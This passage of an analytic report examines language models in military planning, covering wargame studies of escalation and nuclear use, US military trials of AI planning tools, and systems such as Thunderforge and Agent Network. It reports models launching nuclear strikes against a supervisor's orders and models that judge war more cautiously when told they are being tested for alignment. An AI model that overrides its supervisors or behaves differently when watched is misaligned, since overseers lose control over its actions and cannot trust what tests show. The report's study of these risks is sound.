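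They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But they acknowledged that the game does not measure whether nations achieve their aims, so a model could score well by giving up.

### Experts and simulated teams

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 107 national security experts, who played a wargame in 21 teams. In the game, a US carrier group faces many small Chinese militia vessels near the Taiwan Strait. Teams first set rules for opening fire, including when to use a new AI-guided weapon. In the second move, they plan a response after the weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The models played the same game separately, simulating six-person teams in 80 games for each version of the instructions.

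GPT-3.5 matched the experts on 13 of the 21 possible actions and GPT-4 on 8, where a match means that the difference in how often they chose the action was not statistically significant. With 21 human teams, the standard error of a frequency can be as high as 11 percentage points, so sizeable differences could have gone undetected.

The models were more likely than the experts to escalate in the first move, but the second move showed no clear pattern. Some later papers report only that the models were more aggressive than the experts, which overstates the result. Simulating the team's discussion made the models more aggressive, but this brought them closer to the experts. The measure of aggression is also crude, because 12 of the 14 options in the second move, including gathering foreign intelligence, count as aggressive.

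One result is relevant to orders passed down a chain of command. The president's priorities put protecting US service members first and avoiding escalation third. With these priorities in the briefing, GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often. GPT-4 became less likely to hold fire but no more likely to shoot first.

The simulated players rarely disagreed, which Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony". Describing them all as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Hogan and Brennen (2024), in *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models*, got a different result with the leaders of two invented countries. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 games when they told both leaders to avoid war at all costs, and in 14 of 20 when they told both to pursue national goals even if it meant starting a war. The results may differ because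 Hogan and Brennen specified what each leader wanted, while Lamparth and colleagues described personalities.

### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a longer game between two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each country was led by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, which made 21 games, with 329 turns in total across seven scenarios. Every turn, each side forecast the other's move, announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally made a nuclear-level action more extreme than the model had chosen, and only the side that took the action knew the change was accidental.

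Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95 per cent of the games. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases an accident escalated a less severe action chosen by GPT-5.2. No model chose any of the eight available concessions or withdrawals. After a nuclear-level action, including a threat, the opponent de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

GPT-5.2 seemed to do much better with a deadline. It lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a time limit. A campaign planner will often have a deadline too, such as the 20 days in the island example.

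The rules of Payne's simulator probably account for part of this, because they can make going nuclear and refusing to concede good play. The simulator gives territory to the side that escalates further, and a big enough lead in territory wins the game. Threats of strategic attack count in full only after someone has used a tactical nuclear weapon. One scenario also told the models, "The side that strikes first will likely survive and dominate."

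In response to the charge of priming, Payne points out that the three models behaved very differently in the same scenarios. This is good evidence that the scenarios did not dictate the models' choices, but the scenarios may still have pushed all three towards escalation. Payne acknowledges that the effect of deadlines is also hard to isolate, because the games with deadlines had different stories from those without. Still, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons even in a dispute over mining rights.

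Park and colleagues treat crisis simulations of this kind as a sign that language models could become important in automated planning. Payne's models reasoned skilfully about credibility and deception, but a skilful strategist can still choose a level of violence that its government would reject.

### One model, several answers

Later studies have tested stronger models, but on single decisions instead of long games, so they do not replicate Payne's work. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 151 expert-written scenarios. In the crisis scenarios, where the models played advisers to real nuclear-armed states, they chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of responses and nuclear threats in 8 to 22 per cent, depending on the model.

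Part of the gap from Payne's 95 per cent is arithmetic. His games averaged about 31 decisions, counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the share of games with at least one use would be:

1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47

The rest must come from other differences, such as the rules, the scenarios and the models.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, used a much starker test, in which nine models advised a nuclear power whose enemy could not retaliate. The instructions presented this as a board game, told the models to win and did not mention civilians. GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies:

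| Set-up | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues, advice to a real state | Under 2% of responses |
| Payne, no deadline | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | 100% of games |
| Touchent, enemy cannot retaliate | 93–100% of runs |

The rows are not strictly comparable because a game contains many decisions, but the figures vary far too widely for any one of them to describe how GPT-5.2 behaves in general.

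Small changes in wording can also affect a model's decisions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, playing a side that was already winning, launched in 40 per cent of Touchent's English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Adding an instruction to do all its reasoning in English raised the rate in the English runs to 93 per cent. Identical prompts can also produce different advice. In Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer in all five runs only 43 per cent of the time.

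In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked twenty models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence that told the models they were being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3. The chance of success was the most important factor for 17 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties were the most important for 12 with it.

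More capable models may not be more restrained. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes simulations in which better reasoning did not prevent catastrophic actions, and models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. None of these studies includes the strongest models available at the end of 2026.

### Stakes and human judgement

Elbaum and Panter see sensitivity to prompts as good news because a staff can write better prompts, but the staff must know which words matter. Few officers would expect the language of a model's reasoning to determine whether it recommends a nuclear strike. Rivera and colleagues warn that their own prompts probably affected their results, but say that military users will also have to give models goals and background. The wording will therefore influence real advice too.

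A more basic objection is that nothing real is at stake in a game. This is also true for human wargamers, but they bring a fear of war with them. Payne suggests that fear restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and that models may lack it. Rivera and colleagues told their models that the actions would have real-world consequences, and the models escalated anyway, but it is unclear whether they believed what they were told. Chupilkin's result suggests that good behaviour in an obvious safety test is weak evidence of restraint elsewhere.

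*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six recent models with students on US master's programmes in four crisis exercises. The models chose the same action as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random choices would match 17 to 33 per cent of the time, and the models' second-round choices matched the students' little better than chance. The models justified their choices mostly in terms of cooperation and stability, with little adversarial reasoning, which is hard to reconcile with a general tendency towards war.

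Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers, partly because experts disagree so much that a fair comparison would need a large and varied group. The historical record doesn't provide a clear human baseline either. Payne notes that the apparent strength of the nuclear taboo may be partly due to luck, since every crisis between great powers so far has ended without the use of nuclear weapons.

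The studies show that a model's advice on using force can change with the deadline, the language or one added sentence, but they don't establish that language models are more warlike than people. In a planning chain, the lower levels would receive that advice as a firm order, even though a small change in the prompt could have altered it.

### What the simulation loop leaves out

Even with a cautious model at the strategic level, the simulation loop below it can favour escalation. Suppose a tanker from a neutral country refuels the submarines around the island. Plan A leaves the tanker alone and lands the supplies in 75 per cent of simulated runs. Plan B sinks it and succeeds in 88 per cent. A simulator that scores tonnes landed, losses, time and targets destroyed will rank Plan B higher, because it does not model a neutral government that might enter the war. Plan B could save the island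 and still cause the wider war that the strategic plan was meant to avoid. The ban on attacking home ports would not prevent this, because it does not cover tankers.

This concern is older than language models. Rivera and colleagues cite Emery's 2021 study of RAND wargames, which found more use of nuclear weapons in heavily computerised games. Emery suggests that this was because the computer models left out the non-material costs of war. A loop that used Payne's simulator would be even more biased toward escalation, because the simulator's rules reward the side that escalates further.

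To compare the plans properly, the loop needs the probability q that sinking the tanker widens the war, and a value for how bad that would be. Count a supplied island as 1, a lost island as 0 and a wider war as −w, whatever happens to the island. Plan B is then better only if:

0.88(1 − q) − wq > 0.75, or q < 0.13 / (0.88 + w)

If a wider war is no worse than losing the island (w = 0), Plan B is better when q is below 15 per cent. If w is 10, q must be below about 1 per cent. The government should set w, rather than the simulator, because the choice is political.

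Estimating q would require modeling what the neutral government learns about the sinking, whether it believes it was an accident, what its public demands and what it can do in return. The enemy's leaders would have to be modeled similarly, including their options far from the island, such as attacking a city. Their responses would also have to feed back into the combat simulator, because subtracting a fixed penalty at the end would miss how a new enemy might change the fighting by closing a port or sending more submarines.

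*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) extends Rivera and colleagues' design to legal risk and moral harm. Some measures of this kind are easier to add because they don't require predicting anyone's reaction. For example, a program can check a plan for strikes on civilian targets.

Simulated political reactions are much harder to validate than simulated sonar ranges. Even if analysts found 20 comparable crises and none led to a wider war, the true risk could still be as high as 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the risk is below 1 per cent would take 299 such crises. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) compares models' choices with the record of territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015. The comparison can show whether models behave like past leaders on average, but not how a particular government would react to the sinking of a tanker.

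Language models could play those governments. According to Hogan and Brennen, RAND had a wargame with automated players in the 1980s, though those players followed expert rules. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) tested language models on the Middle East conflict of 2026 as it unfolded, and found them less reliable in politically ambiguous situations with many actors than on economic and logistical questions. A staff could still have several models play the neutral government, with different aims and in different languages, to search for dangerous reactions. If any run led to a wider war, the staff would have a reason to take Plan B to the political leadership. The plan could still be dangerous if no run did, because the models might all have missed the same reaction.

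## Experiments with military planners

In a headquarters, a language model would normally work with officers, who give it the problem, check its answer and correct any errors. Its value depends partly on how well they do this, which experiments without people cannot measure. Since 2025, the US armed forces have run several trials comparing planners with and without AI. Each covered one level of command, and most covered one planning step.

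### DASH-1

The US Air Force runs a series of trials called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each one, software developers quickly build tools for one kind of decision, and military operators try them. The first took place in Las Vegas in April 2025. *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that four companies and an Air Force coding team worked with American and Canadian air battle managers, who direct aircraft during missions. Henley works in public affairs for the Air Force, so her articles are the official account.

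The tools had to work out which actions, such as attacking an enemy, rescuing a crew or resupplying a unit, were possible, permitted and desirable. Battle managers first worked through a simulated combat scenario with only their usual tools, then worked through similar scenarios with the new software.

The average decision took a seventh as long with the software as without it. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as the people did alone, and produced three times as many valid solutions. The colonel in charge described its errors as "on par with human error".

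Everyone worked without the software first, so practice could explain some of the improvement, though probably not a sevenfold one. The Air Force could have separated the effect of practice from that of the software by having half the crews start with the software. Henley does not give the number of battle managers or decisions.

If "on par" means that the software had the same error rate as people, it made more errors in total because it proposed more solutions. For example, if people propose 10 solutions and two are wrong, software that proposes 30 at the same error rate gets six wrong, and someone has to find them.

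### DASH-2

The second trial, in summer 2025, had the narrower task of choosing the best available weapon system for an already identified target. Six companies and a team from the Air Force unit hosting the trial took part. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the developers watched crews work without help and then built tools for them. Final demonstrations compared crews with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality.

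The best-known result comes from Major General Robert Claude, who worked on the programme and told reporters that people produced three courses of action (COAs) in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that the tools were 400 times faster per COA. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. Planners short of time can't read that many, so a tool's ranking of its options matters more than the number it generates.

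Some of the options would not have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gives the example of choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloudy weather. Such an error is hard to spot because the weapon, aircraft and target all look reasonable. To catch it, the officer has to know how the weapon finds its target and think of the weather.

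Henley reports that the software was as accurate as people, while Claude stressed that its plans were not always viable. Both can be right if the crews made as many mistakes as the software. Neither gives an overall error rate, but Henley mentions one case in which 70 per cent of recommendations were valid and one change to the algorithm would have raised that to above 90 per cent. If only 70 per cent of 6,000 solutions were valid, 1,800 would be faulty.

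Ten options from the same tool can also share a fault. If the tool doesn't account for cloud cover, every option that relies on an infrared sensor may fail.

Claude put the errors down to the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in every factor and check.

### DASH-3

In September 2025, operators from the US, Canada and the UK tested tools from six companies and the host unit. This time the tools had to generate whole courses of action, with sequences of actions and alternative paths. The problems included planning an air strike, rerouting aircraft after damage to their home base, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled, drifting navy ship.

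The results looked much better for AI than those of DASH-2. According to Henley, in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the tools could generate courses of action in under a minute, taking account of risk, fuel, time and routes. Ninety-seven per cent of the best tool's options were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48 per cent of their options met that standard.

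Colonel John Ohlund, who led the team behind the trial, said the tools were "up to 90% faster", but a drop from 19 minutes to under one is a reduction of about 95 per cent. The two figures may come from different measurements.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* reports only that the Air Force evaluated the options. Neither article names the judges, gives their criteria or mentions whether they knew which options came from software. The last point matters because a neatly formatted plan can look more competent than one a crew typed in a hurry.

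The Air Force also published a score for only the best of the seven tools. That score may be too high, as with plans picked for their simulator scores. If 85 per cent of every tool's options were viable and the judges looked at 30 from each, the best tool would score about 93 per cent on average through luck. Luck cannot explain the gap between the best tool's 97 per cent and the human crews' 48 per cent. The other six tools could have scored anywhere from 96 per cent to less than the human crews, so a headquarters would need to know a tool's own score before buying it.

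The conditions were hard on the human planners. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately taken them outside their normal training and put them under pressure, giving them an hour to solve problems that involved several armed services. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The planners also worked with unclassified substitutes for their usual networks and data.

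People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's intent to spreadsheets on missiles and jammers. People forgot or misremembered some of it. The company with the best tool had first standardised the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the written parts for its software. The one-minute figure excludes that work. If the preparation took 40 hours and the tool saves 18 minutes per problem, it would take about 133 problems to recover the time. The preparation could be worthwhile for a headquarters that uses the same data every day, but not in a sudden crisis with unfamiliar forces.

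A fairer trial would have given the crews the cleaned-up data too. DASH-3 is good evidence that well-prepared software can outperform stressed people on unfamiliar problems, but much weaker evidence about an experienced staff using its own systems.

The trial used a simulated combat scenario, but neither article reports that anyone ran the options through a simulator, and no unit carried them out. "Viable" therefore seems to mean that a plan looked workable to the judges, not that it was likely to succeed against an enemy.

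A simulator might not have caught the infrared error from DASH-2. Henley writes that the DASH simulations did not fully include weather, so people added it by hand, such as by announcing that an airfield had closed. A planner that revised its options in a simulator without clouds would have had no reason to choose a different weapon.

Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant outputs, in DASH-3. He also said none of the six companies' tools was ready for planning staffs to use. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, described some of the output as "about 80% solutions" that gave people a good starting point. Henley gives no score for plans that people had improved from the tools' output, although the Air Force expects to use the tools this way.

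### Later Air Force trials

The Air Force has continued the series, but fewer results have been published. *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026) describes MASH, a two-week follow-up in May 2026. Ohlund said early trends showed much faster decisions, as in the previous trials, but the analysis was still under way.

In September, *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reported on another DASH trial, in which a Space Force officer led a crew that included Air Force battle managers. The organisers collected workload data and concluded that people in both services have the same difficulty sorting large amounts of information under time pressure. Neither Host nor Edwards gives a viability rate, so it is unclear whether the 97 per cent result holds for other crews and problems.

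### A staff of 14 against a team of two

The US Army's Command and General Staff College tested an earlier step, mission analysis. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Weist and Kepley, 2026) compared a staff of 14 students, who used very little AI, with two students who built AI agents on a platform from the software company Palantir. Both teams had to produce a mission analysis briefing for the same scenario.

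The pair divided the work among four agents:

- The first read the scenario documents, doctrine and commander's guidance, and listed tasks, limits, assumptions, shortages and risks.
- The second described the terrain and the enemy, using the order, its intelligence annex and the relevant doctrine.
- The third combined their work into a timeline, a problem statement, a mission statement and criteria for comparing COAs.
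- The fourth turned everything into a briefing.

The 14 students took about five hours. The pair took two, including an hour setting up the agents. If everyone worked the whole time, the students used about 70 hours of labour and the pair used four. The stages listed for the students add up to 5.5 hours, so the five-hour total may leave out their half-hour of rehearsals. The pair's two hours include no separate time for rehearsing or for checking the agents' work.

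Weist and Kepley rated the AI briefing as 60 per cent equivalent to the students' version, or 90 per cent when they excluded the slides that depended on maps and diagrams. The agents could describe a map in words but not draw one, and the intelligence section scored only 30 per cent. But the AI's problem and mission statements were clearer and more concise than the students'.

A score of 100 per cent means an exact match with the students' work, so AI loses marks wherever its work differs, even where it is better. If both teams misread the order in the same way, the mistake counts as a match. Weist and Kepley do not explain who did the scoring or how they weighted the parts.

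The AI briefing left out some elements, including risk assessments. Weist and Kepley blame these omissions on gaps in the agents' instructions. The omissions were hard to catch because the fourth agent could not see the original documents. Omissions were also the most common kind of failure in *MA-Bench*, the larger test of mission analysis by language models alone.

With only one team on each side, the time saving is uncertain too. If staffs without AI took five hours on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 hours, about one pair of such staffs in six would differ by three hours or more by chance. Two people also spend less time coordinating than 14 do, and the experiment did not include a two-person team without AI, which would have shown how much of the gain came from the smaller team.

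Weist and Kepley themselves also object that a fluent AI document can hide conflicts between priorities that a staff would uncover by arguing about them. They think careful human review can prevent this, but the experiment did not test whether it does.

### Wargames at the Army War College

A flawed AI plan caused more trouble in a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a course for officers on theatre army staffs, which work at the operational level. One team could use Scale AI's Donovan system, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network. The organisers discouraged the team from using it at the outset because of problems in earlier experiments, but the players asked it for a solution as soon as they could.

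Donovan's plan looked sound but did not account for limited resources. The players noticed this only after 30 minutes of play, and even then one of them defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." According to Wilcox and Metcalf, the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

In the game, the team that had asked for the plan also found the problem and could fix it. In a real chain of command, several subordinate staffs might have spent those 30 minutes writing orders based on the plan, and all would have had to start again.

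In an exercise earlier that month, student strategists developed a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's first recommendation. The scenario had not mentioned Taiwan. The facilitator thought Taiwan was important, but the students did not consider it and the AI did not suggest it.

One missed topic is too little evidence for Wilcox and Metcalf's conclusion that generative AI cannot make the inferences that unprecedented situations demand, especially since the students missed it too. A simpler explanation is that the AI stuck closely to the documents it had. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal and do not give the size of the teams. GPT-4o is also much weaker than the models available by late 2026, so a current model might have noticed the resource limits.

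### The claim of 36 per cent faster planning

No published study supports the most impressive figure for planning above the tactical level. The figure concerns Thunderforge, a planning system that Scale AI is developing for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, according to Breaking Defense (2025). *Media Monitor* (2026), an October 2026 item on the news site Newsroom America, summarised a Breaking Defense piece about the system. According to this summary, "a leading defense research organization" independently tested planning teams, which completed mission analysis 36 per cent faster than control groups, with work of equal or higher quality.

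The summary does not name the organisation, which does not appear to have made a report public. The same item describes an e-book from Scale AI, and the company's advertisement for it, *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, uses the same figure. Until the testers publish their results, the figure is best treated as a claim by the company that sells the system. Scale AI's longer paper, *The Agentic Coalition* (July 2026), urges European members of NATO to adopt this kind of AI but does not mention the figure and leaves "operational evidence" to later papers.

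The advertisement also applies the 36 per cent cut to "strategic and operational planning time", whereas the summary mentions only mission analysis. If mission analysis takes 30 per cent of total planning time, doing it in 36 per cent less time shortens the whole process by only about 11 per cent.

The phrase "36 per cent faster" could mean that the teams needed 36 per cent less time or that they worked at 1.36 times the speed. A five-hour task would take 3.2 hours in the first case and about 3.7 hours in the second.

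The claim about quality also needs a sample size. Suppose graders mark each team's work out of 100, and the marks have a standard deviation of 15 points between teams. With five teams in each group, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of 9.5 points. If AI lowered quality by 10 points, the testers could not tell the drop from chance.

A gain of about a third is plausible, since the staff college pair saved even more time. A trial with control groups would also be better evidence than a comparison of two teams. But readers cannot judge this trial without knowing how many teams took part, how experienced they were, what they had to do and who graded their work.

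### How much of the speed remains

Generating options is only part of the work, so AI will save less time on a finished plan than the headline figures suggest. In DASH-2, Claude concluded that people would have to check the AI's options for the foreseeable future. If each option takes a minute to check, whoever wrote it, ten AI options take about ten minutes to generate and check, and three human options take 19. That makes AI about six times faster per option, rather than 400 times. The advantage shrinks further if subtle errors take longer to find, or if most of the extra options are not worth reading.

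The time taken by other planning steps also limits the gain. In the Air Force's model of the process, generating COAs is one of 13 steps towards a plan that units can carry out. If each step takes 19 minutes, the whole process takes just over four hours, and cutting one step to a minute saves 7 per cent. The Air Force also wants AI tools for the other steps, which would save much more time but create more points at which errors could go unnoticed.

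The trials did not measure how such errors affect the level below. To find out, the organisers could give a separate convoy staff two theatre plans, one written by people and one with AI, without revealing which was which. They could then count the tasks in each plan that the staff can carry out with its actual ships and fuel, and measure how long it takes to repair the rest.

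## Systems announced and in use

Outside the laboratory, AI does far more at the bottom of the planning chain than at the top. In 2026 the US armed forces used it on a large scale to find and rank targets in Iran. They were also paying for software that drafts campaign plans and tests them in simulation, but most of what is public about that software comes from contracts, announcements and exercises. The main American projects compare as follows:

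| System | Levels | Does a simulator test its plans? | What it passes to execution | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderforge, a planning assistant for theatre commands | Operational | That is the aim; first trials in 2025 | Draft plans and orders for staffs to finish | Contract, vendor statements, reports on an exercise |
| GenWar Sim, a plain-language interface to a combat simulator | Mainly tactical | Yes | Nothing; analysts receive the results | Developer's statements |
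| Agent Network, agents that advise commanders | Campaign planning to single strikes in the original order; mainly targeting at launch | The launch statement mentions none | Options for a commander to choose from | Official statements |
| Ender's Foundry, a simulation project | Not specified | It would supply simulations | Not specified | Official order |
| Maven Smart System, targeting software | Operational and tactical | Reports of its use concern targeting | Targets and strike plans, once people approve them | Official statements, press reports of use in war |

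### Thunderforge

Thunderforge comes closest to the campaign planner in the full chain. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) awarded Scale AI the contract in March 2025. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, two theatre headquarters, Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, were to get it first, for campaign development, theatre-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment. The military wanted software that could summarise large amounts of information, draft plans and orders, wargame courses of action (COAs) automatically and compare their risks. In the island example, that would cover most of the theatre staff's work, from choosing sailing dates to dividing the escorts.

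According to Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025), Scale AI leads the project, Microsoft supplies language models, and the defence company Anduril builds Scale AI's models into its modelling and simulation software, Lattice. IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* adds that several agents, each acting as a digital staff officer, criticise the same plan in parallel and flag weaknesses that human planners may have missed.

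Indo-Pacific Command tried Thunderforge in 2025 in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which the headquarters and its component commands face a simulated enemy. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, described the plan in Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025). The staff had already run one exercise with ordinary online AI tools. In the second half they would add Thunderforge's simulation and its assessment of courses of action.

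It is unclear how much simulation the staff used. IEEE Spectrum reported after the exercise that the command had tested "some" of Thunderforge's capabilities, that the project was still at an early stage, and that its connection to military-grade simulations, including a DARPA system called SAFE-SiM, was still to come. The exercise may therefore have tested the agents' drafting and criticism more than a full simulation loop. Because component commands took part, it could also have shown how many tasks in an AI-assisted theatre plan the level below could carry out, but neither article gives such a count.

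Bryce Goodman, who leads the programme for DIU, acknowledged the risk of errors. IEEE Spectrum gives the example of a convincing plan that sends a warship straight through Australia, which a simple map check would catch. Goodman's broader worry is that a plan can look thoughtful until someone examines the reasoning and finds it unsound, which is harder to deal with.

By October 2026 Scale AI was advertising "real-world results" from both commands, including the 36 per cent time saving that no published study supports.

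### GenWar Sim

The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) is working on the narrower problem of getting a plan into a simulator. The US military already has a widely used combat simulator, the Advanced Framework for Simulation, Integration and Modeling (AFSIM). But a team of specialists often needs a month or more to set up one scenario, according to Breaking Defense's *Johns Hopkins is building classified versions of its AI wargaming tools*. Kelly Diaz, who manages the laboratory's AI wargaming programme, said she still couldn't do anything in AFSIM after a week of training.

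A GenWar Sim user describes the forces and their actions in plain English. A language model turns the description into AFSIM inputs within minutes, AFSIM runs them, and the user can look at the result and try something else. Deep Green's test team did the same kind of translation by hand.

Faster translation makes it much more practical to test and revise plans in simulation. If specialists needed two days to enter each revised convoy plan, entering ten revisions would take 20 working days, as long as the whole operation. At ten minutes each, all ten would take less than two hours, leaving the staff more time to study the results.

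The language model can still make things up, but the simulator rejects inputs that make no sense. Andrew Mara, an APL department head, said this prevents results such as landing 16 aircraft on the moon. The safeguard only works for impossible inputs, though. If the user asks for two escorts ahead of a convoy and the model puts them behind it, AFSIM will run the scenario without complaint. Suppose a scenario has 40 details and the model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, independently. The chance that all 40 are right is:

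0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

One scenario in three would then contain at least one mistake, and the score would give the user no reason to suspect it. The software could reduce the problem by showing the user a map and a plain-language summary of the inputs before each run.

AFSIM can also resolve only some of the questions that matter in a campaign. Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim* describes its rulings as physics-based, which suits questions such as whether a missile can reach a ship, but physics cannot determine whether an enemy commander will give up the blockade after losing two submarines.

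When Johns Hopkins APL described GenWar Sim in October 2025, a person still had to read each result and think of the next plan. The laboratory wrote that AI players "will also be able to" propose and test their own moves alongside human analysts. A person is slower than an AI player but more likely to notice when the best plan depends on something odd in the simulator.

APL has a second tool, the Strategic AI Gaming Engine (SAGE), for the strategic level. It simulates meetings such as those of the US National Security Council, with chatbots replacing some or all of the participants. Chatbots can also play foreign leaders and the umpire. James Miller, a former Pentagon official who now works at APL, admitted that the version without any people "loves to go off the rails", but argued that even the stranger results can give users ideas. A staff could run hundreds of such games in a few days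 and look for patterns. However, games that use the same language model are not independent of each other, so a pattern may come from the model's own tendencies, such as the tendency to surround the enemy in one of the layered game experiments.

SAGE and GenWar Sim together cover the strategic and tactical levels. Linking them would let a strategic decision in SAGE lead to a simulated battle in GenWar Sim. APL has set up an experimental group, GenWar X, to develop ideas that span its existing tools, though its announcement does not mention this link. Parts of the US defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies have asked for versions that run on classified networks. Secret data could make the simulated enemy more realistic, but outsiders could not check it.

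### Agent Network and Ender's Foundry

*Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), a memo dated 9 January 2026, is the clearest official statement that the US wants linked AI planning across the levels of war. The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. In the memo, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered seven "pace-setting projects". One of them, Agent Network, was to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result, so the phrase covers everything from the theatre commander's plan to a single strike.

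Another of the seven, Ender's Foundry, was to speed up AI-enabled simulation, along with what the memo calls "sim-dev and sim-ops feedback loops". Hegseth did not define these terms, but they probably mean that simulation results guide the development of new equipment and software, while simulations and real operations inform each other. For the convoys, planners might use reports from sea to correct the simulated speed of the ships, and the updated simulator might then show that the fourth convoy has to leave a day earlier.

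Such a loop could correct some of the errors described earlier, because operations produce data that no peacetime test can provide. The data would still come from a particular war, so planners may learn from strikes on Iran how quickly crews can rearm an aircraft, but little about how a convoy would fare against modern submarines.

The memo describes each project in only one sentence and does not connect these two. An agent could draft campaign plans without using a simulation from Ender's Foundry. The memo's classified annexes may contain the details.

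The Agent Network, which the department launched in June 2026, was narrower. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". The department's AI office leads the project with the commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Palantir, the company behind Maven, and a smaller firm called Lumbra supply the technology. The agents do not select or strike targets on their own. The statement mentions battle management and decision support but not campaign planning or simulation.

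In the island example, the agents in this description might report a submarine on the surface and list three aircraft that could attack it. They would not decide when the convoys sail, or whether an aircraft should leave a convoy unprotected to sink that submarine. The department publicly announced only the lower half of the range in Hegseth's memo, though it may add campaign planning later or may already be working on it in secret.

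Hegseth had also ordered a first demonstration of each project, by the people who would use it, within six months, or by 9 July. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, wrote in August that the department had missed this deadline and had said nothing about the projects' status. The second point is too strong, since the department had announced Agent Network in June. But that announcement was not a demonstration, and it contains no test results, only a promise of "rigorous testing" throughout development and use.

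In the memo, Hegseth asked for figures on how fast projects deploy, how quickly they complete an operational cycle, how much they are used, and their "mission impact". The first three can improve while the plans get worse. A convoy-planning tool that produces a faulty schedule in ten seconds, and that every staff uses, would do well on speed and usage. A good measure of mission impact would reveal the problem, but the memo leaves the department's AI office to define one.

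Hegseth wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release. That pace is difficult for linked systems because changing one layer can disrupt another, as it did in the network-defence experiment. Kane and Chaudhry report that the number of companies cleared to supply frontier models for the department's most secret networks rose from one to eight in May 2026. If each releases a new model every two months, the department will have 48 models a year to test, almost one a week. It could reduce the work by choosing only a few.

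A defence intelligence security official who was not part of the project told Defense One that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*).

The same article cites a theoretical objection by Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP. He argues that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token it writes, so it must fail at tasks that need more. The limit applies to a single short answer, but an agent can write out many more steps or call a separate program. For instance, it could use a scheduling program to produce the escort schedule and only explain the result.

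Two later statements suggest that simulation of whole plans was still a gap. *All Players*, a DIU request for proposals due in June 2026, states that the department "lacks the ability to rehearse, validate and iterate" operational plans at the scale and speed of modern war. DIU had itself ordered Thunderforge more than a year earlier. However, an agency asking for new technology has a reason to emphasise what is missing, and this project is mainly about cockpit simulators in which more than 100 people can train together. In *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames*, Losey (2026) reports that a senior Air Force official said on 30 November that AI would transform wargames in the years to come.

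### China and NATO

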